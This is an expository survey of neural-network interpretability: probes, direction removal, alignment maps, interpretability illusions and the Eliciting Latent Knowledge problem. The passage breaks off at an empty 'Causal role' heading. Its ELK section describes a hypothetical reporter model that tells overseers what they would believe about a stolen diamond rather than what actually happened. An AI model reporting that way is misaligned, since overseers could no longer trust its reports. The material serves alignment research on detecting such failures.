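*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that the change in a network's accuracy after removing a probe's direction doesn't establish whether the network needs the property, because the activation usually still contains it. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first entry. Removing that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe can read the second entry perfectly. The network's accuracy collapses if later layers read the first entry and stays the same if they read the second, although the activation still contains y in both cases.

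Jiang tested small networks on three tasks: tracking whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones, composing rearrangements of three objects, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. After a direction was removed from the networks' internal representations, a newly fitted probe came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy in 58 of 60 trained networks. On the bracket task, removing one direction lowered a transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, although a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. On the other two tasks, removing one direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%, which would normally suggest that the networks didn't need the property the probe was reading.

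A better test is to remove the probe's direction, fit a new probe, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance. Elazar and colleagues had already used this method to see how a model's behaviour changes. Jiang added a comparison with removing the same number of random directions, because deleting many directions damages a network regardless of what they represent. On the two tasks where one direction had seemed unimportant, nine of ten kinds of network lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance after the full removal. Removing random directions reduced it by at most 4%.

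One network was an exception. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe was close to chance at telling odd from even, yet the network still did the task as well as before. It evidently didn't need the linearly readable information at that layer, although a nonlinear version may have survived. In larger pretrained networks, the probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs before Jiang reached the limit of 256 removed directions.

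The Othello edits show that changing the reading of the board is enough to change the network's moves in the right way, but not that the network needs a particular direction.

### Is this a world model?

Li and colleagues call the board an emergent world representation, and many researchers have taken it as evidence that predicting sequences can teach a network a model of whatever produced them. The evidence is much better for the network trained on random games than for the one trained on championship games. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues found in 2024 that the championship network could predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When they replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. Cao and colleagues infer that near-perfect decoding of the board is compatible with memorised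 statistics. But even the best probe got 9.4% of squares wrong in the championship network, which is not near-perfect, so that network's failures are weak evidence against the mapping in the network trained on random games.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that has learned Othello uses the board when it learns something new. They gave every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a small set of labelled games, and recorded its predictions for other games. They repeated this with many sets of random labels. If the network generalises from the board, two games that reach the same board should always get the same prediction, while games that reach different boards should often get different ones.

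They scored these two properties separately, with 1 as perfect and 0 as uninformative. For a transformer, the type of network used in Othello-GPT, learning to predict moves barely changed the first score (0.70, compared with 0.71 for a network that skipped this stage) and lowered the second from 0.84 to 0.62. It raised the first score for four other types of network, for example from 0.30 to 0.68 for Mamba, but lowered the second for all four.

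Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal moves. After black's opening move C5, for instance, white would have the same three legal moves if the disc on C5 were missing, so a network that predicts only the next move gains little at that point from distinguishing the two boards. When they trained networks to output the whole board, the predicted boards were often wrong but still had the correct set of legal moves. For all five kinds of network, predictions were also more similar for different boards with the same legal moves than for boards with different legal moves.

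The low second score may be partly due to the random labels. A network with a separate direction for each square would have very similar activations for two boards that differ by one disc, so after a little training it would tend to give them the same label, even if it represented both boards perfectly. The random labels don't explain the first score, because two games that reach the same board should get the same prediction if only the board matters. The extra training may have relied on information about the order of the moves, which the activations also contain. Most plausibly, a network can use the board to find legal moves without relying on it to learn new tasks. Vafa and colleagues' result is therefore stronger evidence against a broad claim about world models than against the mapping from directions to squares.

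*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* responds to such tests by arguing that anyone who claims a network lacks a robust world model must either examine its internals or give a reason to think the behavioural test reveals everything the network can do. This is a fair demand, but the tests are still informative for a user who wants to adapt a network to a new task. In Vafa and colleagues' experiments, the networks with better scores were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as telling which colour had more discs.

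A more specific reply concerns another of their experiments, in which they trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, then trained it further to predict the force of gravity. The formulas that best fitted its answers were nonsensical and differed between samples of solar systems. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of this failure to the way the transformer received positions. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, and the network had to learn which tokens were close together. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors with an R² of only 0.86.

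Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each one received. With only two positions, a linear probe could read the force with an R² of about 0.999, but the measurements of the orbit's ellipse with only about 0.9. With 100 positions, the R² was about 0.998 for the ellipse measurements and 0.9 for the force. They conclude that the first network calculates forces, as Newton did, and the second fits ellipses, as Kepler did. They didn't edit the activations to confirm this. If they are right, a researcher who probed the second network only for force would have found an R² of about 0.9 for a quantity the network doesn't use to predict the orbit.

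## Matching a network to an algorithm by intervention

The Othello edits tested whether a direction stands for the state of one square. Causal abstraction is a framework for similarly testing the larger claim that a network computes its answers with a particular algorithm. The researcher changes one step of the algorithm, changes the matching part of the network, and checks whether both give the same output. The algorithm's predictions take the place of known facts, and every pair of inputs supplies new predictions. But a network's outputs can match nearly all of these predictions even if the network doesn't use the algorithm.

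### Swapping one variable between two sentences

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task called indirect object identification. In its example, the friends Juana and Kristi find a mango at a bar, and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to". The correct continuation is "Juana".

One possible algorithm has a single inner variable, the pattern of the names, where A is the first name and B is the second. If A is the giver, the completed text has the pattern ABAB and the answer is B. If B is the giver, the pattern is ABBA and the answer is A.

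To test whether a network uses this variable, a researcher picks a base text and a source text and runs the network on both. The researcher then runs the network on the base text again, but replaces the part of the activation that supposedly holds the pattern with the same part from the source run. The table gives the algorithm's predictions for three swaps, using invented source texts.

| Base | Source | Pattern after the swap | Predicted answer |
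|---|---|---|---|
| Juana and Kristi … Kristi gave it to | Tom and Anna … Tom gave it to | ABAB | Kristi |
| Juana and Kristi … Kristi gave it to | Tom and Anna … Anna gave it to | ABBA | Juana |
| Juana and Kristi … Juana gave it to | Tom and Anna … Anna gave it to | ABBA | Juana |

In the first row, the base has the pattern ABBA, so the network would normally answer "Juana". The swap changes the pattern to ABAB, so the algorithm now picks the second name in the base, Kristi, even though Kristi is the giver. An answer of "Anna" would suggest that the swapped part carried a name rather than a pattern.

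Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Since the answer here is always one of two names, guessing would score 50%.

### Learning which part to swap

The result depends on which part of the activation the researcher swaps. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a tiny network that decides whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. It computes

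h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs.

The proposed algorithm stores x₁ in one variable and x₂ in another, then combines them with "and". Suppose a researcher matches the variable for x₁ to h₁. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the algorithm outputs "true", because x₁ becomes 1 and x₂ is already 1. But the network takes h₁ = 0.60 from the source and keeps h₂ = 0.94 from the base. The total is 1.54, so it outputs "false". This is the only failure among the 16 possible pairs of base and source, so the accuracy is 15/16, or 94%.

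The network's weights rotate the input by 20 degrees. Rotating the activation back recovers x₁ and x₂ as separate coordinates, and swapping the first coordinate gives the predicted answer for all 16 pairs. The algorithm does match the network, but its variables correspond to these rotated coordinates rather than to individual neurons.

In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, learns it from the swaps:

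1. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and the number of coordinates for each inner variable.
2. Rotate the activations of a base and a source.
3. Copy the variable's coordinates from the source to the base, undo the rotation, and let the network finish its computation.
4. Adjust the rotation to make the algorithm's predicted output more probable, and repeat with many pairs. The network's own weights never change.

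The rotation is the alignment map. If the variable has a single coordinate, the map gives it a direction v of length 1, and a swap changes the base activation h_b to

h′ = h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v,

where h_s is the source activation. The base keeps everything except its projection onto v, which now equals the source's.

The Othello directions came from probes trained to read the board, so the edits were a separate test of those directions. Distributed alignment search instead picks a direction because swaps along it succeed. High accuracy on held-out pairs then shows that the swaps also work on more pairs of the same kind, which is weaker evidence that the network uses the variable than a separate test would give.

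Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a network that compares two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. At the first layer, the score was 100% for an algorithm that works out whether each pair matches and then compares the results. The best match with groups of individual neurons scored only 73%, and an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object scored about 50%, which is chance. These figures are for the data used to fit the rotation.

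A label can be wrong even when it gets a perfect score on an intervention test. Geiger and colleagues also trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found what seemed to be a variable for whether one word implies the other, again with an accuracy of 100%. But by applying another rotation within that variable, they could separate out a representation of one word's identity, with an accuracy of 97% to 98%. The network had apparently stored the two words, not the relation between them. The original test couldn't distinguish these possibilities because swapping both words also swaps the relation. The same check on the network that compares pairs found no stored objects, with an accuracy of about 51%, so it gave no reason to change that network's label.

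### Unrestricted maps fit any algorithm

A rotation can find only variables that lie along straight directions. Since networks may store some concepts in other ways, a researcher may want to allow more flexible alignment maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that without any restriction on the map, except that it must be invertible, the test loses all its value. Any network then matches any algorithm for its task perfectly, under five assumptions:

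1. It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for all finite texts.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have a number of its own, the network computes these numbers in an order that fits the algorithm, and every layer has at least one number to spare.
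5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

Most of these assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights. The third can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that language models can produce all their outputs in practice.

The mango text shows roughly how the proof works. By the second assumption, the activation determines the whole text, so a map can put the pattern in one coordinate and everything else about the text in the others. After the swap in the first row of the table, the coordinates describe an impossible text, in which Kristi is the giver but the pattern is ABAB. Because no real text produces this combination, the map can convert it back into any unused activation that makes the network output "Kristi". By the third assumption, such an activation exists. The map therefore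 computes the answer, and the network only outputs it.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, much like the theorem that contrast-consistent search can reach its lowest loss with any yes-or-no property. It doesn't show that training will find the map from limited examples, or that a map fitted to some inputs will work on new ones. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, since it needs perfect information about the network's activations and what they lead to.

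### Untrained networks that match the algorithm

Training does find such maps, at least in part. Sutter and colleagues returned to the task of comparing two pairs, using reversible neural networks as flexible alignment maps. The match became much worse at the third layer with linear maps, as Geiger and colleagues had found, but was nearly perfect at every layer with flexible ones, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the type of map. The most flexible map still reached over 80% accuracy on a small network that had random weights and couldn't do the task.

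One algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, stayed at about 50% with every type of map, although the theorem covers it. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the activations do seem to contain the object's identity.

They then tested the name-pattern algorithm on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With flexible maps, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size. The models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, and their match got worse after training.

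Sutter and colleagues tracked the match for the largest model through training. The model began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map gave a nearly perfect match from the start. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own, as one would hope from a test of what a network has learned, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as support for linear representations, but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too.

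The perfect match on untrained models had a simpler weakness. The test texts were new, but they reused names from the texts used to train the map. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they found no match for the untrained model with 410 million parameters. For the trained version, flexible maps still matched perfectly and linear maps still did reasonably well. The flexible map had probably relied on particular names, just as part-of-speech probes can rely on words from their training data. A match is decent evidence that training the network produced something related to the variable if it holds for new names and the same kind of map gives no match in an untrained network.

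A match between a network and an algorithm is not evidence that the network uses that algorithm and no other. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a network to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)", where each letter stands for whether two inputs are equal. The formula "b and (a or c)" always gives the same answer but has different intermediate steps. With linear maps, the two versions scored differently at later layers, but with flexible maps, both were almost perfect at every layer. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues showed more generally in 2025 that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match several different parts of it.

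### Swaps that open an unused route

Linear maps can't build a lookup table of this kind, but they can produce false matches in another way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that takes a number x, computes the activation (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃,

which always equals x. The natural reading is that h₃ carries x to the output. The first entry, h₁, varies with x but is disconnected, since the output ignores it. The second, h₂, could change the output but is dormant, since it is always 0.

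Next, we swap along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that leaves out h₃. With 3 as the base and 5 as the source, the activations are (3, 0, 3) and (5, 0, 5). Their projections onto v differ by 2/√2, so the swap adds (1, 1, 0) to the base and gives (4, 1, 3). The output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, the same as if the swap had copied x from the source. This happens because the inputs differ in the disconnected entry, h₁, and the swap uses that difference to change the dormant entry, h₂, which affects the output.

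Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. To detect it, they remove the disconnected part of the direction and repeat the swap. In this example, the remaining direction is (0, 1, 0). Both activations are 0 along it, so the swap has no effect.

They found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, in a version of the task with the two names. Wang and colleagues had earlier traced how this model does the task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and heads in later layers use that signal to pick the other name. Layer 8's MLP, the small neural network that each activation passes through, sits between these two groups of heads and contributes very little.

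Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction in this MLP and another in the full activation after layer 8. They swapped the values along each direction between texts with the two names in opposite positions, so a successful swap makes the model rate the wrong name as more likely. The table shows the percentage of the right name's lead over the wrong name in the model's output that each swap removed. At 100% the model rates the two names as equally likely, and above 100% it rates the wrong name as more likely.

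| What the swap replaced | Preference removed | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole activation after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in that activation | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP had a large effect, although swapping the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the direction's disconnected part reduced its effect by about 70%, compared with about 10% for the direction after layer 8. Disconnected directions are easy to find in this MLP, since at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions have no influence on anything later.

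Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. According to a later paper, *Parasite Features*, they argue that a network may store a feature along a direction that later layers read only in part, so a disconnected part of the direction is not a sign of error.

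Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their small example. The activation (x, 0, x) has a projection of x/√2 onto v, and the output weights (0, 2, 1) have a projection of √2. Their product is x, so v accounts for the entire output, and the contributions at right angles to v cancel out. One could equally call v the real route and h₃ half of a pair that cancels. They reply that in a transformer, this redescription would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as an MLP and the running total that passes between layers.

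The dispute is thus partly about whether a network's components are the right units for explaining it. If they are, the GPT-2 figures are good evidence that the model doesn't normally do the task through the direction in the MLP. The two sides are also closer than you would expect from the papers' titles, since Geiger, who co-wrote both the distributed alignment search paper and the reply, also co-wrote the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

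### Reading one direction and writing another

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader kind of false match, in which neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant. It wrongly joins a discriminating direction, along which activations separate by some property of the input, with a steering direction, which changes the output when the activation is pushed along it. Both directions may be real parts of the model but unrelated to each other.

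A linear map that can stretch as well as rotate is able to read along one direction and write along another. A swap then has the form

h′ = h_b + [r·(h_s − h_b)]w,

where r is the direction it reads, w is the direction it writes, and the only requirement is that r·w = 1. For a pure rotation, r and w are the same.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues illustrate this with an absurd grammar rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A competent model continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". Suppose the first entry of the model's activation is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and the model chooses a plural verb whenever the second entry is positive. The activation is then (−1, −1) for the sentence about the man and (1, −1) for the sentence about the woman.

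Let r be (1, 0) and w be (1, 1). In a swap from the woman to the man, the difference along r is 2, so the swap adds 2w = (2, 2). The result is (1, 1), and the man's verb becomes "are". In a swap from another masculine subject, the difference is 0, so the verb remains "is". Both results match the absurd rule, even though the model never uses gender to choose a verb.

A rotation has to write along the direction it reads, so it can't amplify a small difference, but it can produce the same result if the two groups are far enough apart. If the first entry were −3 for the man and 3 for the woman, a swap along (1, 1)/√2 would move the man from (−3, −1) to (0, 2), which also gives "are". Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever a model has a discriminating and a steering direction and the gap between the two groups is clearly large relative to the spread within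 each. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

The experiments used maps that rotate the whole activation and then apply a further linear step to just two coordinates. With such a map, the subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural in Pythia 1B on held-out sentences. Rotations alone had a weaker effect in Pythia 1B and a Qwen model, but did about as well in GPT-2 Medium.

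They also made the topic of a review control its sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B. Swapping between a food review and an entertainment review increased the probability of the intended word, "positive" or "negative", relative to the other by a factor of 37. None of the nouns or adjectives in the test appeared in training. Testing on new names had exposed the false match in untrained Pythia, but testing on new words doesn't expose this one, because the discriminating direction generalises to them.

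### The carry digit in Llama

The carry digit in addition is a more plausible variable than the idea that gender controls the number of a verb, which no one would seriously propose. To add 27 and 64, one adds 7 and 4, writes 1 and carries 1 to the tens, which gives 91. Adding 18 and 11 requires no carry. If a network has a variable for the carry, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81.

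Mueller and colleagues proposed this variable in a benchmark for interpretability methods, but rotations did not find it in Llama 3.1 8B. The slightly more flexible maps did, most clearly at layer 20, where swaps changed the answers as predicted. Someone who looked only at interchange intervention accuracy would conclude that the variable exists and that rotations were too limited to find it.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues conclude instead that the map joined two unrelated directions. They removed the two dimensions it used and let the model continue. Its accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% (± 0.13) after removing two random dimensions. The model's accuracy evidently depends little on these dimensions at that layer. As they note, the model may still use them, because language models can compensate for missing parts. Jiang's experiments with repeated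 removal give a similar reason for caution, since the information may also be available along other directions.

Better evidence comes from changing what the variable is supposed to do. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained new maps to make the carry change the answer by some number other than 10. With a change of 3, for example, the swap should turn 91 into 88. No sensible method of addition works like this, but the maps reached an accuracy of at least 96.6% for every number from 1 to 9. Like a control task, this experiment keeps the inputs and makes the rule arbitrary. Since the same method succeeds with 3, its success with 10 is weak evidence of a real carry variable. Llama may still represent the carry in some other way, perhaps a nonlinear one.

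### Where ordinary inputs lie

Since these maps act on two coordinates, Sutter, Yao and colleagues could also plot what a swap does. They moved activations to points across the plane of those coordinates and recorded how the output changed.

For the carry digit and for the absurd rule of grammar, the two groups of ordinary inputs lay on one diagonal of the plane, and the output changed along the other. Suppose sums without a carry lie at (−1, 1) and sums with one lie at (1, −1). A swap replaces only the first coordinate, so it moves a sum without a carry to (1, 1), where the answer changes but no ordinary sum lies. Moving the same sum to (1, −1), where the sums with a carry lie, would not change its answer. If the plane represented the carry, that move should have the largest effect.

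They compared this with real agreement in number, where "key" takes "is" and "keys" takes "are". Using the same type of map on Pythia 1B, they found that singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form. The direction that separates the inputs was no longer at right angles to the direction that changes the output, and the two could be aligned. Moving an activation to where ordinary plural subjects lie is then enough to produce a plural verb.

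This comparison includes only one faithful feature, so it can't show how often the picture would mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues treat a right angle as one sign that two directions are unrelated, not as a definition, and their theorem also covers unrelated directions at other angles. A steering direction may be active for other ordinary inputs, in which case a false swap could produce activations that also occur without intervention. For the absurd rule, knowledge of English grammar is enough to reject the match whatever the picture looks like, but researchers lack such knowledge when they propose an algorithm for a task they don't already understand.

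## Facts nobody can check: the diamond in the vault

Anyone who knows English can reject a rule that ties verbs to gender, and the rules of Othello determine the colour of every disc. But a capable model may represent facts that the people studying it have no way to check. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, which works on making advanced AI safe, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) present a thought experiment about such facts. They ask how to train a model to report what it knows when people can't tell whether its answers are right.

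### A predictor and two reporters

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of it, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The system learns to choose actions whose predicted video looks good to human judges. Some action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and put a photo of it in front of the camera. The video would still look fine. To predict that video accurately, the predictor has to take the photo into account, so its internal state should contain information about the tampering.

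A second part, the reporter, reads this internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" It does the job of a probe, although it may be far more complex. Researchers train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also be right in difficult ones.

Two different reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and converts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether it is inside the room. The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

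| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | the diamond | "yes" | "yes" |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | an empty pedestal | "no" | "no" |
| A thief takes it and holds up a crumpled photo | an obvious photo | "no" | "no" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | the diamond | "no" | "yes" |

Researchers can use the first three cases in training, because people label them correctly. People would label the fourth case "yes", so including it would favour the human simulator. Holding back some of the labelled cases as a test wouldn't distinguish the two reporters, since both get those right too.

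Getting labels from someone who knows more makes the fourth kind of case rarer but doesn't eliminate it. Christiano and colleagues imagine that one person operates the vault, tries to fool the others, and then supplies the labels. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could discover. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that simulates this observer would give an answer that contradicts the operator's label. A reporter that simulates a more careful observer, who checks all 100 flaws, would match the label but still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

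*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about this problem. The first shows that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every system that earns the best possible score under all conditions reports what the evaluator believes, not what the system itself believes. The second shows that even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, provided the training method does not favor some of the systems that earn the best score over others. The second theorem establishes only that a simulator is possible, not that it is likely. It also does not rule out methods that examine the reporter's internals as well as its answers.

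Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the model divide the world into the same variables, while Christiano and colleagues focus on what happens without this assumption. People might think in terms of solid objects, for instance, while the predictor represents only atoms. Finding which parts of the predictor's state correspond to human concepts such as "diamond" is called ontology identification, and is the same task as finding a correct mapping.

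### Rearranging a world of three objects

A result from logic suggests that facts alone can't identify such a mapping, however many there are. Suppose a world contains only a diamond, a camera and a robber, and its language has three names, one predicate and one relation. We can rearrange the objects so that the camera takes the diamond's place, the robber takes the camera's and the diamond takes the robber's, and then change what every word refers to to match.

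| Expression | Ordinary meaning | Rearranged meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Gem" | the diamond | the camera |
| "Cam" | the camera | the robber |
| "Rob" | the robber | the diamond |
| "is a stone" | true of the diamond | true of the camera |
| "films" | true of (camera, diamond) and (camera, robber) | true of (robber, camera) and (robber, diamond) |

"Gem is a stone" is true in the ordinary sense. It is still true in the rearranged sense, because "Gem" now refers to the camera and "is a stone" now applies to the camera. "Cam films Gem" is also still true, because it is now about the robber and the camera, and "films" now covers that pair in that order. "Rob is a stone" is still false, because "Rob" now refers to the diamond and "is a stone" no longer applies to the diamond.

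The same thing happens with any one-to-one rearrangement π. If a name referred to the object a, let it refer to π(a). If a relation R held between a and b, let the new relation R′ hold between π(a) and π(b), and between no other pairs. Then

R(a, b) is true exactly when R′(π(a), π(b)) is true.

A sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" also keeps its truth value, because that depends only on the truth values of its parts. Sentences about every object or some object keep theirs too, because π reaches each object exactly once. Every sentence in the language therefore keeps its truth value. Three named objects allow 3! = 6 interpretations, including the original, and ten allow 3,628,800. Someone with a complete list of the true sentences still couldn't tell from it which interpretation the speaker had in mind.

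In *The Limits of Realism* (2013), Button gives a similar example with cats and calls the general result the Permutation Theorem. The best-known version of the argument is from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who showed in 1981 how to reinterpret a language so that "cat" refers to cherries while every sentence keeps its truth value. Gottlob Frege and Rudolf Carnap had used arguments of this type much earlier.

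Putnam argued against metaphysical realism, the view that the world is the way it is regardless of how anyone thinks of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) summarises the wider argument as a dilemma in which realists must accept either that a theory could pass every conceivable test and still be false, or that the reference of words like "cat" is massively indeterminate. Putnam thought both options absurd and rejected this kind of realism, but he still accepted that people can talk about cats.

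### An honest translator with the wrong dictionary

One critic of Christiano and colleagues' report has applied this reasoning to neural networks. The predictor's internal states correspond to the objects, and the teacher's answers correspond to the sentences. The reporter supplies a dictionary that connects the teacher's words to the states. Training rewards any dictionary that makes the teacher's answers true. The right one connects "diamond" to the predictor's representation of diamonds, but another might connect it to the representation of eggs and adjust the other words to fit. In the critic's view, this kind of truth is easy to achieve because some dictionary can always make the answers true. The problem remains even if the reporter is honest in the sense that it never misstates what its dictionary implies.

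The critic concedes that more facts would eliminate many wrong dictionaries. Accidental matches between eggs and diamonds eventually fail, and even close structural matches probably fail under enough scrutiny, because few physical things have exactly the same structure. A penalty on complexity would also help.

However, the critic gives two reasons why this may not be enough. One is that the predictor may contain a model of human thinking. A dictionary could then connect "the diamond is in the room" to the predictor's representation of what the teacher believes. That dictionary would match the teacher's answers no matter how many there were. The critic doesn't consider this a fundamental obstacle, since some predictors may not model people at all.

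The other reason comes from a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1930. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* explains that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true. A reporter could therefore work out what the teacher would answer and then construct a dictionary that makes this answer true. This would also work on new questions, so held-out facts wouldn't expose it.

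The first reason seems more important for actual networks. A reporter that constructs a new dictionary for every answer is a human simulator with an extra step, and requiring one fixed dictionary for all questions would exclude it. The critic suspects that a network might learn to construct such dictionaries without simulating the teacher, but presents this only as a research question. Still, the general worry about unrestricted dictionaries is sound. It has the same source as the theorems that an unrestricted alignment map can match a network to any algorithm for its task and that contrast-consistent search can reach its lowest loss with any yes-or-no property.

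Even the right dictionary can mislead people whose concepts are too coarse. The critic imagines a vault in 1763 that holds a lump of jade. Nobody yet knew that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a process turned the jadeite into nephrite, a predictor that distinguished the two would represent the change, but the correct answer to "Is the jade still there?" would still be "yes". The owner might have cared about the difference but had no words to ask about it.

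### Natural properties and "just more theory"

The philosopher David Lewis replied to Putnam in 1984 that some properties are more natural than others. Diamonds share a crystal structure, while the members of a class containing one diamond, two cameras and some eggs share nothing comparable. According to Lewis, a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits what people say with it, so "cat" refers to cats and not to the rearranged class that makes the same sentences true.

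Putnam had already answered proposals of this kind by calling them "just more theory". If a realist adds the sentence "Words refer to natural properties" to the list of truths, a rearrangement can give "natural" and "refer" new meanings that make it true. Lewis responded that an interpretation must actually assign natural properties to words, and that one that fails to do so is wrong whatever sentences it makes true, including this one.

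Lewis has the stronger argument when it comes to networks. A penalty on large weights, like the one in ridge regression, directly changes which reporter the training produces. It isn't a sentence that the reporter could reinterpret. But Lewis's reply only helps if the properties that training favours are the ones people mean. The linear representation hypothesis rests on a similar assumption, since it treats properties that lie along a direction as the natural ones for a network. For the vault, the corresponding assumption is that the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator.

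### Simple and fast reporters

A direct translator may be simpler than a human simulator. It only has to locate the predictor's representation of the diamond, while the simulator has to model everything a person knows about vaults, cameras and thieves to predict that person's conclusions. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalising complex reporters, but they objected that the translator may have to grow with the predictor while the simulator doesn't. Suppose the simulator always needs 1 million parameters. If a small predictor represents solid objects, the translator might need only 10,000, so the penalty would select it. But the translator might need 10 million for a huge predictor that represents only atoms or fields, and the penalty would then select the simulator.

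Penalising slow reporters has a similar weakness, but they find it more promising. The predictor has already computed what happens in the vault, and a translator can reuse that work, whereas a simulator has to go through the human reasoning from the start. This advantage could grow with larger predictors, but it disappears if the human reasoning needed for the training questions is easy.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describe 197 proposals. Of these, 32 won prizes because they seemed to overcome the counterexamples known at the time, and the judges then supplied new counterexamples.

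One group of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. A vault where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has faked the footage can produce the same video. The human simulator gives the same answers for both because it uses only the video, while the translator gives different ones. But a reporter could use the rest of the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video. Its answers would then vary between the two vaults without being any more accurate.

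Other proposals penalised sudden changes in the answers. Suppose a thief takes 1 second to raise a screen in front of the camera, then halves that time with each new attempt. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody watching can see it. The translator's answers hardly change from the ninth attempt to the tenth, but the simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe". However, the predictor's state may not change smoothly with the world. If it resembles a list of sentences, inserting "not" changes the list only slightly but changes its meaning a lot, so an accurate translator's answers would have to jump too.

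A third group of proposals would limit how much of the predictor's state the reporter can use. The simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, while the translator could stop earlier. But Christiano and colleagues describe a thief who first tampers with the camera and decides only later whether to steal the diamond. After the tampering, people are certain to think the diamond is safe, but it may still be stolen. A reporter rewarded for stopping early would say at that point that the diamond is safe. Restricting the reporter to a few fixed activations also fails, because the predictor may not store a given fact in a fixed place.

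These counterexamples describe hypothetical predictors. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can think of a plausible case in which it fails, because they want one that works however capable AI becomes. They say a practical attempt would use many of the ideas they rejected. Their counterexamples are good evidence that no such penalty guarantees the right reporter, but weak evidence that a particular penalty would fail on a particular network.

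### Causal role

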